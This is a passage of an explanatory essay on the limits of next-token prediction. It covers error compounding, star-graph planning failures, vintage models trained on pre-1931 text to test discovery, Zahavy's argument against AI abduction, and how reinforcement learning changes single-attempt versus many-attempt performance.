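P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

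where k is the number of key tokens. Suppose that a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent, and that the other errors don't matter. The answer is then correct 40 per cent of the time, instead of 0.004 per cent.

That only postpones the problem if key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text. A 10,000-token answer would have 900 key tokens and about a 0.01 per cent chance of being correct. To avoid exponential decline, Arbuzov and colleagues need the number of key tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the text, which might happen if even a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test.

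Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10 per cent chance of correcting the mistake at each later step. As the text gets longer, the share of time it spends on the right track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91 per cent. LeCun's formula describes the same model with no chance of correction.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as a wrong answer that the user has already acted on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore gives each answer an error budget, and counts the model as having drifted only when it has committed to a meaning from which the right one can't be recovered. If every step carries at least some fixed risk of such a commitment, the chance of avoiding one again falls exponentially with length. The size of that risk has to be measured, and it surely differs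 between a casual essay and a proof.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions on a simple task that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models completed the first turn almost perfectly.

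If the models had stayed 99 per cent accurate on each turn, they would have had an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns when it answered without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the models did worse than LeCun's formula would have predicted from their accuracy on the first step.

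To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more false totals they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they too got worse when the record contained errors.

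This resembles the way Codex wrote more bugs when its prompt contained buggy code. Here, though, the earlier errors come from the model itself, so a few accidental slips can lower the quality of everything it writes afterward.

Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations. It may also have helped that the record left out the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each new turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also reduced the effect in ordinary models, without new training. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully remove the effect.

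Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add up more than six numbers, while GPT-5 with reasoning added up 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Under LeCun's assumptions, that would mean about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and the task is much tidier than real work, but an error rate of 1 per cent per step is clearly not inevitable.

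### A map with one hard choice

A different objection is that training may never produce a good predictor. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, points out that LeCun's formula assumes that e is small. If a model knows the right next step 99 per cent of the time, a program that checks its work and backtracks might correct the answer, but nothing can correct it if the model has learned the wrong rule.

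Their example is a map shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a centre. Each place on the map has a random number. The model sees a shuffled list of the links, then the starting point, which is always the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the route. A small map might look like this:

- Links: 21→68, 7→31, 12→40, 7→55, 40→3, 90→16, 7→12, 55→21, 31→90
- Start: 7
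- Goal: 68
- Answer: 7, 55, 21, 68

An easy way to solve it is to work backwards from 68. Only one link leads to 68, and it comes from 21. Only one leads to 21, and it comes from 55, which is next to the centre. The model never has to choose between arms this way, and it can then write the route in the forward order.

Ordinary training doesn't teach this method. When the model has to predict 21, it has already been given the correct answer so far, "7, 55", so it can find the link that starts with 55 and copy the number at the other end. The same trick gives 68 after 21. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

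The cheat fails at the first step, because three links start with 7. To choose 55, the model has to trace the whole route back from the goal before writing anything. The other steps no longer help it learn this, since it can already predict them without using the goal. It has to learn the entire backward search from the first step alone, and a search with one faulty part gives the wrong arm, just as one with every part faulty does. If each of five parts had ten candidate operations, the model would have 100,000 combinations to try, with nothing to show which were closer to correct.

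The experiments support this. After training on 200,000 maps, the models got the training examples right, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Once on the right arm, they rarely made a mistake, even on routes of 40 places, so the accumulating errors LeCun describes did not cause the failures.

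Two changes to the training fixed the failure. One was to write the answer backwards from the goal, so that each step followed from the one before. The other was to hide the correct answer during training, so that the model saw only the map and a row of dummy symbols and had to predict every place on the route at once. With no earlier steps to copy from, it learned the places nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre. These are the percentages of new maps that GPT-2 Large solved after each kind of training. Route lengths include the centre.

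| Map | Ordinary | Answer reversed | All steps at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 places | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 places | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms, 5 places | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, 5 places | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 places | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Predicting all the steps at once is hard, and on the largest maps the model couldn't learn even the training examples. Smaller models nearly always failed at it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes this method as inconsistent. Reversing the order is more dependable, but someone has to know which order makes the problem easy.

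Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories, because a novelist often decides how a conflict will be resolved before writing its beginning. With Sutskever's detective novel, for example, a model might learn to name the murderer from the clues without learning to choose a murderer first and plant clues to match. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture, and they had not shown that very large models fail even on the maps.

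### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to tasks where the aim is to produce something valid and new. One of its examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects shoes and spies.

In the simplest version, a hidden network links each "parent" to a set of "children", and the model has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The natural method is to pick the parent first, then two of its children. During training, however, the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can work out the parent from them. Training therefore doesn't push it to plan the parent in advance, and it has to learn which children go together pair by pair.

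This takes far more data. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links but 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings, counting each child paired with itself. Ordinary training failed almost completely on the star maps, but here the model can still learn the task eventually, which is why Nagarajan and colleagues call their result one of inefficiency.

Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. For a model with 2 billion parameters, adding a loss for predicting several tokens at once raised the score almost fivefold on two of the four tasks, and by less on the others. Models trained without this loss failed mainly by repeating training examples. In three of the tasks, no part of the answer naturally comes first, so reversing or reordering the text would not help.

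Nagarajan and colleagues found another way to get variety. They put a meaningless random string before each training example and then gave the trained model new strings. The model produced varied, valid answers even when it always chose its most probable token. The researchers tentatively suggest that a random string at the start may let the model settle on one idea and carry it through, whereas sampling at a higher temperature makes a fresh random choice at every token.

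These tasks are very different from writing a good joke. New answers had to follow the same pattern as the old ones. On real news summaries, predicting several tokens at once made the larger models' output only slightly more varied. The study also left out reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

### Work that never reaches the page

In the star maps, the steps that would have helped were in the text, but they came after the decision that depended on them. Most published writing leaves such steps out. A mathematician may spend a month on false starts and then print a proof that opens with the right definition. A model has to predict that definition without the false starts to work from, using the same fixed number of computing steps as for any other token.

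*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as a compressed record of the thinking behind it. It proposes having a model infer the missing thoughts and adding them to the training data. The hope is that a predictor will learn more from each document if the data includes how the author might have got from one sentence to the next.

Theory gives good reason to think that missing steps matter. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a next-token predictor can learn it. The texts must contain the intermediate steps of the calculation, but the predictor can be as simple as one that scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens before it.

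Malach's main example is parity. The input is a row of zeros and ones, and the answer says whether a certain set of positions, which the learner has to discover, contains an odd number of ones. If the training data contain only inputs and answers, standard methods need a number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ for a row of n digits, which is about a trillion for 40 digits. If the data also contain a running tally, each step needs only the last tally and one more digit:

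- Relevant digits: 1, 0, 1, 1
- Tally: odd, odd, even, odd

Malach shows that even shorter workings are enough, since the number of intermediate tokens can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. In general, a predictor that does more in each step needs fewer written steps but can be exponentially harder to train.

Malach also trained a fairly simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers by writing out every stage of long multiplication. It had 775 million parameters and no attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate each token to earlier ones. It was exactly right on 96.9 per cent of new pairs of numbers. GPT-4, which had no such training, had scored 5.3 per cent in another group's test.

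This is consistent with the failure on the star maps. The models easily learned to write the route in reverse, which puts the intermediate steps first and the hard choice last. Written steps helped with the two-hop questions for much the same reason.

The theorem guarantees that suitable training texts exist, but somebody still has to write them, and Malach warns that they may be expensive or even impossible to obtain. People can write out the steps of long multiplication because they know them, but nobody can write out the steps that someone wiser than any living person would take to reach a conclusion. The theorem therefore removes one barrier to a model matching the people who wrote its training text, but gives little evidence about whether it can surpass them.

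### Prediction itself, or one way of training it

The loss favours the right method on the star maps, although the maps are sometimes taken as proof that predicting text can't produce planning. On a new map with five arms, a model that can't tell the arms apart has an average loss of at least ln 5, or 1.61, on the first step, while one that works backwards has a loss of zero. An ideal next-token predictor would solve every map. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to the process of optimising the next-token objective, since a transformer can learn the solution when the objective changes slightly.

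Results from newer training methods support that diagnosis. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100 per cent accuracy on every star map tested, after training transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an ordinary predictor still did no better than a random guess among five arms. Diffusion models, which start from a blank text and can fill in its tokens in any order, were nearly perfect, though some training runs stalled. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model work through several future tokens internally before choosing the next one. It did substantially better than ordinary predictors on mazes and Sudoku.

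All these models still learn by predicting existing text. If they predicted it perfectly, the ceiling argument and Sutskever's reply would apply to them as much as to ordinary models. The star maps are therefore an objection to one way of training a predictor.

The objection may still be serious in practice, because most language models have learned mainly that way. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of upcoming tokens in models' internal states while they wrote out their reasoning. For the next two tokens, the real token was among the five best guesses more than half the time, but accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern. A method that reads internal states can miss plans stored in another form, but the result suggests that these models work out much of their reasoning as they write it.

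The missing intermediate steps are a limitation of the training data, and adding worked steps to the text reduces it without changing the objective. A model that reasons in writing can also use more computation on a hard question by producing more tokens before it answers.

By contrast, better prediction doesn't remove a model's tendency to repeat its own mistakes. Even a perfect predictor that made a few mistakes early in a long answer would go on to make more. Lowering the temperature makes early mistakes rarer, and deleting them from the prompt removes the evidence that more are likely to follow. Otherwise, something other than the next-token loss has to make the model favor a correct continuation over a likely one.

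## Whether a predictor can reach ideas its sources lacked

Most tests so far had answers that somebody who wrote the training data knew, or that followed from facts in the data. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a much harder one. Developers would train a language model only on text written up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a way to judge general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a *Nature* feature on such tests.

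*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes giving an AI the knowledge that existed before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery independently. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, Hassabis described another version in May, in which an AI given text from before 1905 would try to arrive at special relativity, and said that current systems "clearly can't" do it.

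An ordinary modern model can't be used to test whether a model could discover relativity, because it has read countless explanations of the theory and might remember them. Telling it to act as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably help. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge can still affect the answers, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. A vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, can't have memorised the answer if the researchers have kept later text out. The researchers also know what a correct answer looks like, because somebody later found it.

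If a model passed, it would have produced an idea that none of its sources contained. On that question it would meet the second standard, which requires beating the best author in its data. The fourth standard requires work that no person could have produced, and the model wouldn't meet it, because Einstein reached the theory from much the same sources.

### A model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, one of the largest vintage models, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation, to separate the effects of old text from those of the model's size.

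The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on standard tests overall. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from errors in reading scanned pages. In a controlled experiment, training on the raw output of conventional scanning software was 30 per cent as efficient as training on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Scanning errors therefore put a vintage model at a disadvantage unrelated to its originality.

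To see how talkie coped with the future, the researchers measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise here is the usual loss in different units:

bits per byte = (1/B) × Σ −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token, and B is the length of the text in bytes, which for English is roughly the number of characters. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

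*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces a vintage model called TypewriterLM, compares several models on text from before and after their own cutoffs. These are some of the results in bits per byte:

| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
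| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

For talkie, this means the typical probability it gave to each character fell from about 45 to 33 per cent. But such figures are a weak measure of foresight, because new names, changes in writing style and events that nobody could have predicted all raise a model's surprise. TimeCapsuleLLM had the smallest increase in surprise, but it was also the worst of these five at predicting text from its own period, so its predictions had less room to get worse.

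Levine and colleagues want to know whether vintage models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines in Alan Turing's 1936 paper. In a more modest first experiment, they gave vintage models and their modern twins short programming problems in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades after 1930. The prompts included solved examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. This many attempts makes the test lenient, since a model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one right.

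The vintage models did far worse than their twins, although they slowly improved with scale. All their correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, which seems fair. But shift ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1930, so the model was applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation.

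### Text from the future

Some later text got into talkie's training data despite a filter meant to remove it. When a user asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues also found that it could give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book or when an old book has a modern introduction. Newer scanning software also sometimes inserts modern facts, because it relies on models that can generate text that isn't on the page.

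Even a small amount of later text in the training data could invalidate a test of discovery. If the filter missed one token in a million, talkie would have been trained on 260,000 tokens of later text, about as much as two novels. A single paragraph on relativity among them might be enough for the model to repeat the idea and appear to have discovered it.

Post-training can also introduce modern ideas. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, the researchers first trained it on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then used Claude, Anthropic's modern model, to judge its answers. After this stage, a smaller version wrote in the numbered-list style of web articles. The base model is therefore safer for testing discovery.

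### Hla's attempt at modern physics

For the GPT-1900 project, also called Machina Mirabilis, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of old text. Hla hoped it would come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity.

After the model learned to predict general text, Hla trained it on physics texts and on examples of following instructions, and then used reinforcement learning. In the version that *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* documents, the model received experimental evidence that conflicted with the physics of its time and had to reason about why that physics failed. The evidence concerned the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the radiation that hot objects give off.

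In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Dim light of a high frequency can do this where bright light of a low frequency can't, which makes little sense if light is just a wave. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate packets, now called light quanta or photons. Each packet has energy

E = hν

where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. A low-frequency packet has too little energy to free an electron, however many of them arrive.

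Zhang Jiaxin reports that Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but it lacks the rule connecting each quantum's energy to its frequency, which explains the experiment. Isaac Newton had also described light as a stream of particles about two centuries earlier, so the training text probably contained part of the idea. It is also easy to judge the answer generously in hindsight, since nobody would have singled it out if light had turned out to be purely a wave.

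The model usually failed. It wrote plausible physics in the style of old books without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were connected. Hla even gave it a version of the elevator thought experiment that had helped Einstein towards general relativity, but the model didn't arrive at the theory.

The test was easier than Einstein's task in that the model was taught which experiments mattered and that existing physics couldn't explain them. The standard base model's data also included some text from after 1900, as Hla acknowledges in the notes on a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. But the test was harder in that Einstein could build on Max Planck's work on energy quanta from late 1900. *GPT-1905*, a sister model Hla also trained, would make a fairer test because its text includes Planck's early work but not the photon.

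### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail such tests for a more basic reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction infers a rule from a pattern in many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising result. In a letter to a friend, Einstein described an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. Zahavy treats this jump as abduction and argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of it.

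The argument has four steps:

1. Induction couldn't have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly.
2. Deduction couldn't have produced its axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
3. Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences.
4. Language models have no physical experience to draw on.

The first step is historically accurate. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun moved about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws predicted. Mercury orbits the Sun 415 times in a century, so the discrepancy is about one part in 12 million of the angle it covers. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. Zahavy suggests that a program trained to compress the data would probably have done something similar, since adding a planet is a much smaller change than curving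 space and time.

For the third step, Zahavy relies on what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Similarly, a physicist in a sealed elevator accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which is called the equivalence principle.

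Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might also have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by about two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity.

This creates a problem for Hassabis's choice of date. Einstein had the happiest thought in 1907 and published work based on it that year and in 1911. If the training text included German physics journals up to 1911, it would already contain the equivalence principle. The model would still have to come up with the idea of gravity as curved spacetime and find the equations, which would be remarkable, but it wouldn't have to make the jump that mainly concerns Zahavy. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would be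 a better test of Zahavy's claim.

### Is the training objective the obstacle?

The first two steps are about how models learn, and the last two are about what they learn from.

An experiment with simulated planets gives some support to the worry about learning. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model learned something useful but didn't find the law, and instead had a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Zahavy cites the same research as evidence that a model can fit its data without discovering the structure behind it. This casts some doubt on Sutskever's view that predicting well enough means understanding the reality that produced the data.

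A language model, however, predicts text rather than the motion of planets. Even when Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct, it conflicted conceptually with electromagnetism. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at a distance, while electromagnetic effects spread through fields at a finite speed. Zahavy says this conflict, rather than a failed prediction, drove Einstein to look for a new theory, and accepts that an AI searching the scientific literature could plausibly notice it.

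The lack of an error signal matters mainly during training. Because of it, training wouldn't store general relativity in a model's parameters. But a trained model can reason its way to a conclusion it never stored, just as Einstein developed general relativity without an error signal from Newton's theory.

In principle, the next-token loss rewards discovery, because a model trained on text up to 1911 had to predict the papers in which earlier scientists announced their breakthroughs. But such papers are rare, and developers usually mix old and new documents. The model may therefore train on a textbook account of an idea before the paper that introduced it, and can then predict the paper by recalling the textbook. Training on documents in chronological order would prevent this.

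The prediction objective can also work against new ideas when people use the model, because a faithful predictor continues a typical physics paper from 1911 as a typical physicist would. To get general relativity from it, a user would need a prompt that makes such a theory likely, which is the same problem as with Sutskever's imaginary person.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes building systems that can act inside a simulated physical world, as Einstein imagined cutting the elevator's cable. The example is Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. But Genie also learns by prediction, in its case of video frames, so if a lack of prediction errors ruled out new axioms, it would rule them out for Genie too. This suggests that Zahavy's argument depends mostly on experience rather than prediction.

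### Is physical experience necessary?

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gives Planck's discovery of the quantum as a counterexample. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of hν. He reached this assumption through mathematics and didn't need to imagine falling or riding in an elevator.

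Balani and Panda also describe two replies from other writers. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the elevator thought experiment isn't necessary for reaching general relativity, but a vintage model couldn't take Feynman's route because quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. Einstein's equivalence principle may be an example, since it treats the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on as one quantity. Physicists had already published a clue to this, having measured the two as equal to within about one part in a billion.

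Balani and Panda nonetheless agree with Zahavy that language models can't jump. They think that a system needs some physical mechanism that penalizes errors heavily enough to force it to abandon a rule, and that a trained model with fixed parameters has none. This argument is less convincing than their example, since it isn't clear why a contradiction pointed out in the prompt couldn't also force a model to abandon a rule. They also say that Planck had no data pointing to quantization, but by October 1900 he had a formula that fitted careful measurements of radiation, and he introduced the quantum two months later to explain why it worked. Finding a pattern and then looking for assumptions that would produce it seems much more feasible for a language model than Einstein's route.

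*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested whether models can give up a natural assumption when it conflicts with what they are told. In the simplest version of the problem, one item on the left leads to one item on the right through a hidden group in the middle. The natural guess is that the hidden group also contains one item. But the problem adds the conditions that the group has at most three items and that an operation rearranges them, with a second use putting everything back. The operation moves at least one item, but not the one reached from the left. The only solution is a group of three in which the operation swaps the other two.

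Shi and colleagues tested 14 models on similar problems. The three strongest gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions, and found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across 13,300 attempts with the conditions, the 14 models gave the natural answer only once.

So telling models about a contradiction is enough to make them abandon the most obvious way to complete a pattern. But Shi and colleagues supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should satisfy, and the researchers haven't tested whether models can do this. Post-training may also explain some of the models' success.

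Zahavy's claim is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Zahavy says that ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, so a model that solves them can make some leaps of this kind. The remaining claim is that new physical axioms need simulated physical experience. Zahavy limits this claim to the physical sciences, so mathematical discoveries by current systems don't refute it. Text may also supply the relevant experience, since people have written a great deal about falling, riding in lifts and feeling weightless, but nobody knows whether reading all of it is enough.

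Hla's model received the elevator thought experiment in words and still didn't find the theory. It was probably too weak to do the rest of the work even without having to imagine the elevator itself, so its failure may not bear on this question.

### What small models can show

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for the first stage of Hla's model and 2 × 10²² for talkie. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³, which is about 700 times as much as Hla's model and 16 times as much as talkie. GPT-3 is itself very weak by current standards.

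A success by a small vintage model would be strong evidence that prediction can lead to new ideas, provided that no later text had leaked into its training data. We would learn much less from a failure, because a model that can write only one-line programs is too weak to derive the equations of general relativity, whether or not language models in general can reach new ideas.

Researchers could learn more from a model's failures by also testing the skills that the discovery depends on. A vintage model could take an ordinary physics exam from the 1890s, with questions that don't appear in its training text. If it failed the exam, we would learn nothing more from its failure to discover quantum theory. If it passed easily but never produced a new axiom, even with every relevant experiment in the prompt, Zahavy's argument would look much stronger. A modern twin should take the same exam, to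 show how much of the difficulty comes from badly scanned text.

Other vintage models from the second half of 2026 were built to study different questions. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and studied how it explains things its training texts don't mention. It described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which vividly connects something new to what a Victorian writer knew but doesn't help anyone understand computers. Two humanities scholars also mistook about 40 per cent of the genuine Victorian passages they saw for machine writing, so even experts may struggle to judge such writing by how it sounds.

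Larger vintage models would be more informative, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1906 cutoff would leave less text. To build a vintage model comparable to today's best, researchers would have to get much more capability from the same text, perhaps by having the model practise on problems of the period whose answers they can check.

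## What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that the best human experts had failed to solve. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

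In August an unreleased version of Claude had tried to solve the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and failed, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Over decades, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros are where they would all be if the hypothesis were true. Anthropic reported that Claude had raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

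Both results meet the second standard, since on these questions Claude did better than any author it could have learned from. Nobody had written the answers down, so it can't have remembered them, as a vintage model might remember relativity from a misdated book. The fourth standard, work that no person could have produced, is harder to judge. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, though Masullo himself says it is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

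Mathematicians also don't know yet how original Claude's proof is. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would be closer to combining what different specialists know. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the published results that the proof uses, but it is still a working draft.

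These successes don't show what prediction alone can do. Karan and Du (2025) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that developers give the leading reasoning models their abilities by training them further with reinforcement learning. Such models also write long chains of thought, and in this case Claude had a proof checker and a mathematician to work with. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach at first: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give Claude's base model the same problem and help. Outsiders have no access to that model, so they have studied the question in smaller open models.

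### Training on answers that a program can check

In next-token prediction, a model learns from text that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the version that developers use for problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems with a known solution or programming tasks with automatic tests:

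1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't mark the reasoning.
3. The training program compares each score with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
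5. The adjusted model attempts the next problems, and the process repeats.

A common way to make the comparison in the third step is

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards each right attempt and more weakly away from each wrong one.

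The ceiling argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, because the model isn't rewarded for matching what people write. A method the model uses in one attempt out of eight can end up in nearly all of them if it keeps producing correct answers. The scores don't have to depend on what people know, since the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no person has found.

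But if all eight attempts are wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. The model has to succeed occasionally before training can make it succeed often. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes a predictor's existing ones more reliable.

### One attempt or hundreds

To test this, researchers compare models before and after the training, allowing each of them many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

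P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the probability p of success on each attempt is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent, as in the programming test of the vintage models.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a single attempt but lower its score when it gets many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 10 per cent of the time. After training, it might solve six of them 90 per cent of the time and the other four never. Its score on a single attempt would rise from 10 to 54 per cent. With nine attempts at each problem, though, the base model would solve 61 per cent of the problems on average, and the trained model 60 per cent. With 100 attempts, the base model would solve practically all of them.

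Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. These are the percentages of the training problems it solved:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
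| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

On problems held back from training, the score for one attempt rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9.

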